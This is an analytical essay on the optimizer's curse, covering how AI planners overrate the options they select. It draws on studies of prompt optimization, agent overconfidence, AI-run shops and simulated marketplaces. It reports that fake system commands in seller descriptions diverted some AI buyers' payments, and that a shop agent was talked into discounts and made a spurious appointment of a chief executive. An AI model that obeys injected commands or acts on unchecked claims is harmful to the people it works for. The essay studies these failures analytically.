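Suppose the true effects of four changes have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the errors specific to each change have a standard deviation of 4. The measured effects then have a standard deviation (σ) of 5, and true effects account for 36% of their variance (h² = 0.36). On average, the measured gain of the best-looking change will exceed its gain on new questions by 0.64 × 5 × 1.03, or about 3.3 points, where 0.64 is 1 − h² and 1.03 is the expected maximum of four draws from a standard normal distribution.

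The formula covers the best-looking change whether or not the system adopts it. Adopting only changes that seem to help adds a further bias, even with just one candidate. Suppose a change makes the system 5 points worse, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The system will adopt the change only if the error is more than 5 points in the change's favour, which happens about 16 percent of the time. In those cases the error averages 7.6 points, so the system records a gain of 2.6 points on average when it has lost 5.

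Harmful proposals were common. In Hu and Tang's main experiments, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters rewrote instructions for sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The models proposed four changes per round, usually for 20 rounds. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39 percent of later proposals did.

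Hu and Tang tested the system on 600 questions that it had not used to choose its changes. When it chose its changes using 16 questions, its final score on those 16 was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the 600. With 256 questions, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, the system's score on its 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while its accuracy on the 600 fell slightly.

The formula fits these results on average. For changes adopted in the first round using 16 questions, it predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points once Hu and Tang allowed for the extra bias from adoption, and they observed 9.1. But the errors in individual settings were large. On Banking77 the formula predicted 7.0 points and they observed 12.9, and for the smaller model on TREC it predicted 5.9 and they observed 1.9. Each of these comparisons is based on only four to six adopted changes.

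### Lock-in

The formula applies only to new questions, but most such systems use the same questions in every round. The current version was then chosen partly because of luck on those questions, and every later proposal has to beat its inflated score. Suppose the current version scores 10 points too high. A change that really improves it by 5 points, but doesn't benefit from the same luck, will seem to make it 5 points worse. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in.

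Their results are consistent with it. With 16 questions, the excess in the current version's score averaged 7.6 points over the first three rounds, after subtracting the excess it started with, and 13.6 over the last ten. The measured gains from changes adopted against an earlier winner were 5.2 points too high, well below the 9.7 that the formula gives for new questions. The inflated score may therefore have blocked some harmful changes.

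Whether it also kept out useful ones is less clear. About 14 percent of the late proposals seemed to improve real accuracy by less than 1.8 points, and the system adopted almost none of them. But gains that small are within the measurement error, so these proposals may not have been useful at all.

Using new questions in every round would remove this hurdle, but it wouldn't stop the system from adopting harmful changes. In the extreme case, if every proposal were equally harmful, the system would get steadily worse even though each change it adopted appeared to help. Hu and Tang tried new questions in one setting, and the final gain was no larger.

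### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Hu and Tang also tested whether the system would do better if it were harder to convince. The simplest rule, called greedy, adopts the best-looking change whenever it scores above the current version. They compared it with three others:

- McNemar's test adopts the change only if the improvement is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.
- Select-then-confirm picks a change using half of the questions and adopts it only if it also wins on the other half.
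- The Bayes gate shrinks the measured gains, using a prior from an earlier trial, and adopts the best change only if its revised gain is still positive.

The table gives the results on TREC with 16 questions, from eight runs of each model.

| Rule | Real gain, 1.5B model | Real gain, 7B model | Changes adopted in all 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.7 points | 14.0 points | 41 |
| McNemar's test | 6.3 points | 1.8 points | 3 |
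| Select-then-confirm | 15.8 points | 7.6 points | 20 |
| Bayes gate | 12.4 points | 11.5 points | 27 |

With McNemar's test, the system adopted almost nothing, so it avoided most mistakes but also missed most of the available improvement. Over all four combinations of model and task, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points below greedy and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither rule showed any sign of helping. Select-then-confirm didn't remove the overestimate either, because the system used the same two halves in every round. On TREC, its final scores were still 11 to 18 points too high.

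These rules improved single decisions on new questions, mainly by adopting fewer changes. They did not improve whole runs, which reused questions. A planner that properly corrects each choice could still go wrong if it keeps reusing the same evidence.

Reported gains were also too high with newer models and other methods. Qwen3.5-4B tried to improve an instruction that already worked well, using 16 questions. In the four runs planned in advance, the average reported gain was 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and didn't change on Banking77. With GEPA, a published method for improving instructions, the reported gain on Banking77 with 16 questions was 18.8 points, while the real gain was 1.2. On GSM8K, the reported gain was 6.2 points, but the program was actually 0.9 points worse.

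More questions made the reports more accurate but didn't always lead to better instructions. On TREC, the Qwen2.5 models' real gains rose from about 14 points with 16 questions to 24 and 20 points with 256. GEPA's real gains didn't increase. With a fixed budget, smaller tests let it try about ten times as many changes, which seems to have made up for the less accurate scores. Hu and Tang tested only changes to instructions, on models with at most 27 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to systems that rewrite their own code.

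An independent check measured the system's improvement better than any of the rules. Hu and Tang scored the first and the current instruction on 64 questions that the system had never used to make a choice. In runs with 16 questions, this increased the number of evaluations by about a tenth. The check removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The real gain in these runs averaged 6.2 points, so the typical error was still about as large as the improvement. Measuring gains of a few points reliably would take several hundred unused questions.

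## How well AI systems judge the agents and people they rely on

Hu and Tang could measure selection error cleanly because a fixed rule graded every answer. An AI system that relies on other agents or people usually has to judge their work itself, and its ratings may be wrong even before it compares them. The optimizer's curse then adds to any such error.

### Reviewing finished work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured this earlier error in AI agents that write software. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. Other copies of the same model estimated the chance of success. Some made the estimate before the work began, from the task description and the existing code. Others made it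 after reviewing the finished work, and some of these reviewers were told to look for faults first. None could see the test results.

| Model | True success rate | Predicted before the work | Predicted in ordinary review | Predicted after looking for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

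Every average is too high, most by 25 points or more. In ordinary reviews, 72 percent of the failed attempts were given at least a 70 percent chance of success.

A planner that knew its reviewers' ratings were 38 points too high could subtract 38, but it still couldn't tell which work to trust, because the ratings barely separated successes from failures. Kaddour and colleagues measured separation as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ordinary reviews scored 0.58 for GPT, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, none of these is clearly above 0.5.

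Estimates made before the work scored slightly higher, at 0.62, 0.64 and 0.53, even though they were based on less information. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they point the same way for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one task, the model estimating beforehand gave 45 percent and correctly identified the main risk, that the agent would have to guess a technical setting without a reference. A reviewer who saw the finished code found the logic sound and gave it 82 percent, but the code failed. The analysts who trusted Curveball because his design worked made a similar mistake.

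Asking reviewers to look for faults lowered their estimates of a change's chance of success by 12 to 15 points. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change an 85 percent chance. A fault-finding reviewer gave it 25 percent after noticing that another part of the program would discard the new information, and the change did fail.

When most work fails, lower estimates are more accurate even if the reviewer has found no new faults. Looking for faults lowered GPT's ratings of failures by 12 points and of successes by 11, and didn't make it better at telling them apart. It lowered Gemini's ratings by 18 points for failures and 5 for successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. Gemini and Claude seem to have found some real faults, but neither difference is statistically significant, and the fault-finding reviews cost more than twice as much.

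Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether the models were too optimistic because they favoured their own work. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own solutions 74 percent on average and Gemini's 51 percent, while Gemini gave its own 72 percent and GPT's 91 percent. Both models were too optimistic about both sets, so favouring their own work can't be the main explanation. The test was small and did not include Claude.

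Using several models as independent sources did not solve the problem either, because the verdicts they agreed on were usually wrong. Before the work began, all three models agreed in 87 percent of cases on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13 percent of those shared verdicts were right. When the models looked for faults in finished work, they agreed in only 44 percent of cases, and 38 percent of the shared verdicts were right.

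### Deciding which work to take on

Overconfidence also affects which tasks a system attempts. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. All of them were overconfident, though most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. More capable models were less overconfident only in the Claude family.

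In a second experiment, a model received nine offers of work, one after another, and could decline any of them. It earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them, which meant accepting everything would break even on average. After each accepted task, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose, although it had not become better at telling which tasks it could do. It could do this to some extent from the start, but that ability doesn't help a model that accepts every offer. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices and continued to roughly break even. No model completely corrected its overconfidence, even after repeated failures.

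The models' decisions were close to rational given their own estimates of success. So a planner could reason well from its estimates and still choose badly because those estimates are inflated.

The estimates didn't reliably improve as the models got further into a task. In a third experiment, on longer programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, including on tasks they would fail. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident, with its average estimate falling from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three-quarters. But the estimate fell by 46 points on tasks that succeeded and by only 38 on tasks that failed, so the drop didn't help identify which tasks would fail.

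Other studies also found overconfidence. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success on command-line tasks before starting. The least overconfident model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, overestimated its success by 38 and 41 points. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of asking models for their confidence and found that all three produced figures that were too high. It concluded that the figures could help to rank tasks but would need rescaling before they could be used as probabilities. None of these studies repeats Kaddour and colleagues' test on newer frontier models, so it is unclear how much the strongest models of late 2026 have improved.

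The separation scores may also overstate the reviewers' skill. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that a score pooled over many tasks reflects differences in task difficulty as well as real foresight. The overall correlations for Landesberg's judges also mixed the two.

### What selection adds

General overconfidence, like the leniency of Zhou's judges, inflates a rating even when there is only one piece of work to consider. The optimizer's curse is the further overestimation that comes from selecting the work with the highest rating, and it is larger when the ratings are worse at separating good work from bad.

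Suppose a planner wants to rely on one of ten finished pieces of work on different problems. As with GPT, 35 percent of such work succeeds and the ratings average 73 percent. Assume the highest of ten ratings averages 95 percent. A planner that picked at random would overestimate its choice by 38 points on average. The table shows the results of picking the highest-rated piece instead, assuming that the reviewer's underlying scores follow bell curves for both good and bad work.

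| Separation | Chance that the top-rated work succeeds | Overestimate | Change due to selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 35% | 60 points | +22 |
| 0.58 (GPT's ordinary reviews) | 45% | 50 points | +12 |
| 0.70 | 62% | 33 points | −5 |

With separation of 0.70, picking the highest rating raises the real chance of success by 27 points but the rating by only 22, so the forecast becomes slightly more accurate. This could not happen if the ratings were unbiased. It happens here because the average rating is so high that the best work has little room to score higher.

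A planner that knows how past work turned out can correct general overconfidence by rescaling the ratings. Kaddour and colleagues found that this cut GPT's average gap between predicted and actual success from 42 points to 1. But rescaling can't add information. With separation of 0.58, most of the corrected ratings in the example would lie between about 25 and 45 percent, so the planner would still have little idea which work to use, even with accurate forecasts.

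### A shopkeeper who believed its customers

Unlike code, people often have an interest in how they are rated. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), carried out with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt by text message with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Some of them tried to trick it for fun.

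The shop lost money in the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Customers persuaded Claudius to hand out discount codes, and it gave away items including a tungsten cube. Anthropic reports that Claudius also quoted prices for metal cubes without doing any research, and so sold some at a loss. When an employee questioned the staff discount because almost every customer was on the staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

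For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and added better records and a second AI agent, named Seymour Cash, to manage Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80 percent. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and the number of refunds tripled. Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and, according to Anthropic, shared many of its blind spots, so its approval was a poor check on Claudius's judgement.

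Procedures helped more. Anthropic had Claudius look up costs and delivery times before it answered a request for a new product. The prices and delivery times it quoted went up but became more realistic, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. Customers couldn't influence a supplier's price list, so the list was an independent check.

Claudius had no similar procedure for claims about people. When one employee reported seeing several others take items without paying, Claudius asked what was missing, but only so that it could demand payment from thieves it couldn't identify. It then offered the employee who reported them a job as its security officer at $10 an hour. During a vote on a name for the manager, another employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for one suggestion. Claudius accepted this without evidence and then announced that an employee named Mihir was now the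 chief executive of the business. The people running the experiment had to step in.

Anthropic suspects this happened because training the models to be helpful led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. A planner with this weakness would overrate whoever talked to it most, and more conversation would make the error worse. This differs from the optimizer's curse because the models weren't choosing the best of many options.

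### Buyers choosing among sellers

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers tested how AI buyers choose among many sellers that describe themselves (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). They simulated markets for restaurant meals and contractors' services, with AI agents acting for up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase was worth something to the customer only if it met every requirement, and the buyer's task was to find the cheapest one that did.

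In one experiment, some sellers' descriptions included false claims of awards, certificates, 50,000 satisfied customers or food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others inserted text that looked like a system command telling the buyer to choose them. Buyers could question a seller, but the market gave them no outside record of awards to check.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the false claims, though a strongly worded fake command sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Fake commands often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest seller, and invented awards and reviews worked especially well on the two small models. So some AI systems can ignore crude boasts they cannot check. However, these boasts appeared in the seller's first description, when the seller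 had no record of honest dealing.

The buyers seldom compared offers. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, and rarely accepted the third. A buyer that takes the first acceptable offer isn't picking the highest of many estimates, so the optimizer's curse barely affects it. Instead, it incurs regret by missing better offers that arrive later.

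Longer lists of sellers also led to worse purchases. When Bansal and colleagues gave AI buyers 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The optimizer's curse alone doesn't explain this, because a longer list normally improves the choice when all the estimates are equally reliable. Most models contacted only a few sellers however long the list was. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led buyers to start more conversations with unsuitable sellers, one of which might then make the first proposal.

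### An AI manager and a late employee

In 2026 Andon Labs had an AI agent called Luna hire and manage people in a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. Luna ran on Claude models and started with $100,000. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), it held about 20 job interviews by video call with its camera off, each lasting 5 to 15 minutes, and turned down some applicants, including computer science and physics students, because they had no retail experience. An interviewer can learn little in such a short call beyond what applicants choose to say about themselves. Fortune (2026) describes another AI agent that recruited a barista for a café in much the same way, from the job advertisement to the offer.

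Once the shop opened, Luna had better evidence from staff clock-ins and a camera at the front door. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes an exchange in which this employee promised to arrive at 10:45. Luna replied that this was no problem and the shop was always quiet at that hour, and the employee clocked in at 11:08. On another day the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late, and Luna excused each incident separately.

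Luna had written a handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a written warning, but it had lost track of the document. It had independent evidence, but it didn't add it up or compare the employee's promises with the clock records. It could react to a single alarming event, though. When a camera image showed the shop open and empty during a shift, Luna recorded this as a serious performance problem.

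Luna recommended the dismissal only after prompting from Andon Labs. When Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for the handbook, Luna proposed a verbal warning. Luna recommended parting ways after Andon Labs said that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. Accounts of those conversations differ. Mint says that Luna had at first issued no warnings, while The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* says that the logs show repeated warnings and extra training over several months.

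Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, which relays a report by TIME, adds that a member of Andon Labs' staff asked Luna to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Lukas Petersson, who runs the company, admitted that this was a leading question. Luna had accepted the employee's excuses for months and then agreed with the people questioning it, so the dismissal is little evidence of Luna's own judgement. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

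A newer model made the same kind of mistake. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee warned that they would be half an hour late but opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna logged this as "no issue", according to News Anyway, which cites Andon Labs' own account.

Luna's predictions for the business were also too optimistic. Soon after the opening, it predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By August, the balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186 and the shop was still not profitable. TIME attributed the fall partly to lenient management, but five months' rent at $7,500 a month would explain nearly all of it if the rent came out of the same budget.

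Most of what is known about Luna comes from Andon Labs, which owns the shop and chose which logs to publish. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop except to market the company. These incidents may therefore not be typical, though a company promoting AI managers had little to gain from inventing a story about a lost handbook.

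### How covert relationships would differ

No one in these trials told the truth for months so that a later lie would succeed. The sellers in the simulated market lied at the start, and Bansal and colleagues note that neither buyers nor sellers learned from earlier dealings. Anthropic's employees had months to deal with Claudius, but they mostly wanted cheap goods or amusement. A patient deceiver could have bought snacks honestly for half a year before asking for credit on something expensive.

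The AI systems also had evidence that a planner abroad would lack. Tests showed whether code worked, and a clock showed when an employee arrived. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious because it learned the result of each task immediately. The CIA was still relying on its Cuban operatives more than twenty years after it began recruiting them, so a planner in its position could have kept accepting every offer.

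Nobody asked Claudius or Luna to rate many people numerically before the outcomes were known. Without such ratings, researchers can't measure how far an AI system overrates the person it picks, or separate that error from its general leniency. Luna's case involves only a few employees, and the published account focuses on the worst of them.

Leniency might not carry over to covert work. Claudius and Luna dealt with customers and staff in settings where suspicion would usually have been inappropriate, and people could step in when something went wrong. A system told to expect deception might make the opposite mistake and reject honest operatives, as the CIA did for years with Nosenko.

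## Whether a more capable planner would escape the bias

A more capable planner might judge people much better than Claudius and Luna did. It need not overrate what it picks, because the overestimate comes from accepting the highest estimate without adjusting it, and a planner can avoid that. It is less clear whether a planner could learn enough about its own errors to correct them fully. If it corrects them only in part, it may lose the benefit by searching far more widely than a human staff could.

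### A planner with the right prior

A planner that has a correct prior and knows how its errors behave expects no disappointment on average, however many options it compares. The *AISC team report* (2023), from a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, describes the same ideal for AI systems. An agent whose beliefs captured all the available information would anticipate any overestimate. Its choice might still turn out badly, but it would be the best one the agent could have made with what it knew.

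An AI system has some practical advantages in approaching this ideal. It could store its estimate for every option before choosing, so it would know how many options it had compared and how widely the estimates varied. Unlike Garbo's handler, it would have no career that depended on a favourite operative. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* hoped that nobody would be foolish enough to build a superintelligence that deceives itself for social reasons, as people do.

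Another commenter there recommended giving the hardest tests to the options that look best. This can work like sample splitting with much less effort, because even after comparing 1,000 options, the planner needs only one new, independent estimate, for the winner.

### A planner that knows about the curse

A planner that understood the problem might also search differently. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Turner and Baker, 2022) compares two imaginary children, one who wants to work hard at school and one who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. At first they behave alike, but as the second child gets cleverer, he finds plans, such as spending time near a gym teacher she has a crush on, that she rates highly for bad reasons. An agent that wants high ratings has a reason to look for mistakes in the rating, which an agent that wants results would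 have a reason to avoid.

A commenter under the essay applied this to the planner's own method. A planner can consider what would happen if it generated plans in a particular way, as well as what would happen if it carried out a particular plan. It would then foresee that searching every possible plan for the highest score will turn up one that its own evaluation overrates, and it would search differently. Turner replied that he expects smart agents to "convergently wish to minimize the optimizer's curse", because that gets them more of what they want.

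Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, objected that such an agent still takes the best of the plans it does consider. People don't search every possible plan either, yet they fall for scams and join cults. Turner answered that in most of those cases someone else was trying to deceive them. Dai thought many mistaken ideologies came from people honestly trying to answer hard questions. He also asked whether an AI system as competent as a society would have to search as much as a society does, and so come across as many dangerous ideas.

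Turner's answer is of little help to a planner with operatives abroad, because its opponents are trying to deceive it. He also said that he usually considers at most three plans at a time. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is only 0.85 standard deviations. But habit and first impressions may have already narrowed a much larger group to those three. If the first impressions share errors with the later, careful estimates, the planner's choice is subject to some of the bias of choosing from the larger group.

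The planner also has to know where it is likely to be fooled. The analysts who believed Curveball were alert to deception by Iraq but not by their source.

### Rational planners who disagree

A planner can reason correctly and still overrate his own choices in someone else's judgment. Van den Steen (2004) shows this in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* with a model of rational agents who start with different priors. Each agent tries to choose the action most likely to succeed, so he is more likely to choose one whose chances he overestimates than one whose chances he underestimates. Differences of opinion have the same effect in this model as random errors in the basic curse.

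Suppose a planner and an observer each estimate the chance that each of ten plans will succeed. In an extreme case, their estimates are unrelated, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. The plan the planner rates highest then averages 91 percent by the planner's estimate and 50 percent by the observer's. With only two plans, the averages are 67 and 50 percent. The gap is smaller when the two sets of estimates agree more closely.

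If the observer chose the plan instead, the planner would think the observer too optimistic. People who oversee an AI planner should therefore expect the plans it ranks highest to look overrated to them, even if its judgement is as good as theirs. Their doubts would be stronger evidence against the planner if they could point to outcomes it had forecast wrongly.

Priors also affect how a planner explains failure. Suppose a plan works only if an operative has access to the customs sheds and no unrelated accident occurs. The planner and an outsider agree that the chance of an accident is 20 percent, but the planner is 90 percent sure of the access and the outsider only 50 percent. If the plan fails, then by Bayes' rule the planner should think there is a 71 percent chance that an accident happened, and the outsider 33 percent. The planner should still be 64 percent sure that the operative has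 access, while the outsider should be only 17 percent sure.

Both reasoned correctly from their starting points. In *Skill or Luck?*, a 2002 working paper, Van den Steen argues that such biases hinder learning. In the example, the planner's confidence in the operative falls to 26 percent only after a second failure, and a planner abroad may wait years for one.

Van den Steen (2011) argues in *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents* that more data may even make a planner more overconfident about its accuracy. A planner gives more weight to the sources it thinks are precise, so it relies most on those whose precision it has overestimated. Suppose two sources both have errors with a standard deviation of 2, but the planner believes the figures are 1 and 4. It gives the first source 94 percent of the weight and believes the combined estimate's error has a standard deviation of 0.97. The actual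 figure is 1.89, and averaging the two sources equally would have reduced it to 1.41.

If the planner is equally likely to trust each source too much or too little, by a factor of two either way, then it is overconfident 50 percent of the time with one source, 75 percent with two, and 97 percent with five, because one source that it trusts too much is enough to dominate the others.

These models assume that the planner doesn't take disagreement as evidence that its own prior is wrong. A planner that did would move towards the observer's view, and the gap would shrink.

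### When no hypothesis is correct

Abram Demski, who studies the theory of AI agents, had claimed that Bayes' rule defeats the optimizer's curse, also known as the regressional form of Goodhart's law, but withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). The Bayesian argument requires the planner's prior to be correct, or at least to include one hypothesis that describes the world correctly, a condition called realizability. But the planner is a small part of a world that is more complicated than any set of hypotheses it can write down.

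Without realizability, more evidence may not help. Suppose a planner believes that a source is right either 60 or 80 percent of the time, but the real figure is about 71 percent. Correct reports favour the higher figure and mistakes favour the lower one, and at 71 percent the two effects balance on average, so the planner's belief wanders. After 100 reports, there is about an even chance that it will be at least 95 percent sure of one of the two wrong figures, and it may later become just as sure of the other.

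In this case, adding more hypotheses about accuracy would solve the problem. Including every way someone might deceive the planner is harder, because the planner hasn't thought of some of them.

Demski thinks that calibration would help more than Bayesian reasoning alone. A planner is calibrated if no adjustment that depends only on its forecasts would improve them on average. It can become calibrated by comparing forecasts with outcomes, even if none of its hypotheses is true. However, it can calibrate only the kinds of estimate it has seen often. Suppose it has learned the results of 200 decisions, each a choice among 30 equally good plans. If it then starts comparing 1,000 plans, the winning estimate will average 3.2 standard deviations above the true value. Only three or four of the 200 earlier winning estimates will have been that far above the true value.

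Spreading belief over several models doesn't guarantee safety either. Suppose a planner has three models of how the port works and gives them weights of 40, 30 and 30 percent, and the third is correct. One plan scores 10, 10 and −5 under the three models, for a weighted average of 5.5. Another scores 5 under each. The planner chooses the first and gets −5. A planner that searches many plans will find more that do well under the models it favours and badly under the true one.

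Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticising, replied that such losses are limited if bad plans score very badly under the correct model. If the first plan scored −50 under the third model, its average would be −8 and the planner would reject it. Armstrong agreed that the planner has to consider the correct hypothesis. He hoped to ensure this for human preferences by defining them through a procedure, so that the right answer would be included by definition. But a planner can't use a definition to ensure that it considers the right hypothesis about whom an operative works for.

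Demski adds that beating an opponent seems to require some randomness. One method he finds promising is quantilization, in which the planner picks at random from, say, the top tenth of its plans. If one of 1,000 plans has a wildly inflated estimate, a planner that takes the top-rated plan will pick it, while one that draws from the top 100 will pick it one time in a hundred. But quantilization does worse when the options are well evidenced, like those in the earlier simulation. The top-rated of 1,000 such options is worth about 290 on average, and a random one from the top tenth only about 157.

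Choosing at random among the top-ranked options also protects the planner only if few of them are bad. In the pool where an opponent controlled 57 percent of the operatives with outstanding records, a planner who chose at random from that group would still pick a controlled operative more than half the time.

### Accuracy against search

Even if a planner can't remove the bias, better estimates may reduce it by more than a wider search increases it. If the errors are normally distributed and the plans are equally good, going from 30 plans to 1,000 raises the expected disappointment from 2.0 to 3.2 standard deviations of the error. If the planner also halves its errors, the expected disappointment falls to 1.6 of the original standard deviations, less than it was with 30 plans. Cutting the errors by 37 percent would be enough to keep it at 2.0, and a cut of 58 percent would be enough even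 with a million plans.

This seems to favour the more capable planner, but computing power helps more with searching for plans than with getting new evidence. To halve its errors by collecting more evidence of the same quality, the planner needs four times as much for each plan. If it has to spread the evidence it previously used for 30 plans across 1,000, each estimate rests on about one thirty-third as much. The errors then grow by a factor of 5.8, and the expected disappointment rises to about 19 of the original units. A better planner could get more out of its evidence, for example by noticing that two reports contradict each other, but it can't extract information that the reports don't contain.

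Other kinds of error also change the result. In the table, all the plans are equally good, and the figures are in standard deviations of the original ordinary error. In the second row, the errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation. In the last two rows, a few plans have an extra error on top of the ordinary one.

| Errors | 30 plans | 1,000 plans | 1,000 plans, ordinary errors halved |
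|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Heavy-tailed | 2.3 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Normal, but one estimate in 1,000 is 20 too high | 2.6 | 14.0 | 13.3 |
| Normal, but a false belief makes one plan in 50 look 5 better than it is | 3.5 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

With heavy tails, halving every error still leaves the planner worse off than it was with 30 plans, and it would have to cut its errors by about 70 percent to break even. In the third row, halving the ordinary errors barely reduces the disappointment, which comes almost entirely from the rare blunder. A planner could become much more accurate in everyday use and still blunder just as often.

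The last row represents an error in the planner's model. Suppose the planner wrongly believes that dock workers can get into the customs sheds, and one plan in fifty depends on this. Among 30 plans, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one has this flaw. Among 1,000, it is nearly certain, and a flawed plan will almost always rank first. Correcting the belief requires evidence about the sheds, which more precise calculations don't provide. More precision can even make a flawed plan more likely to rank first, because random errors in the estimates no longer put a sound plan ahead of it.

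The *AISC team report* gives a similar reason for doubting that AI systems would escape the bias in practice. The actions that look best are usually unlike the cases for which there is a lot of data, so the agent has to rely on its prior to judge how far to trust its measure of them. Even with a good prior, the exact calculation might take too much computing power. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "extremal" for failures in which a measure that worked well in the ordinary range stops tracking the goal at extreme values.

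None of this is a reason for a planner that shrinks its estimates correctly to avoid a wide search. More search is dangerous mainly when the model the planner uses for the correction is flawed.

### Many copies of the same planner

An AI planner could run many copies of itself and average their opinions. If each copy's estimate of a plan has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r, the error of the average over k copies is:

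error of the average = σ × √(r + (1 − r)/k)

With independent errors, four copies would halve the error. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred copies reduce it by only 29 percent, and adding more would barely help. If a hundred such copies pooled their evaluations of 1,000 plans, they would do over 3,000 times as many evaluations as a single copy evaluating 30, but their expected disappointment would be slightly higher, at 2.3 original units compared with 2.0.

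If every copy overrates the same operative and not the others, averaging can't remove that operative's advantage. Copies with the same training and the same reports are likely to make this kind of mistake. This mistake differs from an error shared between options, which an earlier section showed doesn't change the ranking. Using different models would help only if their mistakes differed, and the models in the tests of finished software work often agreed on wrong verdicts.

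A commenter on Turner and Baker's essay proposed using many evaluators with different training or different information, and favouring plans they agree on. The commenter suspected that a superintelligence searching for high scores could still exploit this method. Different information seems more valuable here than different training. Ten evaluators who read the same fabricated report may agree because nothing in it reveals the fabrication, but one who also has a photograph of the harbour might see that the report is false.

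When each copy manages different operatives, the copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a false story has a one in ten chance of convincing any given handler. Of fifty independent human handlers, about five would believe it. If fifty identical copies judge the story from the same information, either all of them believe it or none does. The average number deceived is the same, but an opponent who finds a story that works on one copy can use it on the rest. However, once one copy discovers the deception, it can warn the others immediately.

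### When results arrive mainly as reports

A capable planner could use feedback to correct many of these errors, but a planner with distant operatives gets little feedback. Suppose it gives its chosen plans an 80 percent chance of success, but only 60 percent succeed. After ten plans, it will typically have seen six successes. A planner whose 80 percent estimate was correct would see six or fewer about 12 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence of a problem. After forty plans, it will typically have seen 24 successes. A planner with a correct estimate would see 24 or fewer only about 0.3 percent of the time, so this is strong evidence. At five plans a year, forty plans would take eight years, and the operatives and the port might have changed by then.

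Correcting the bias takes even longer if the operatives report the results. Suppose they claim success 90 percent of the time when the true figure is 60 percent. A planner that forecasts 80 percent and compares its forecasts with those claims will conclude that it has been too pessimistic. Even perfect records of the claims would not fix this, because the planner needs records of what happened.

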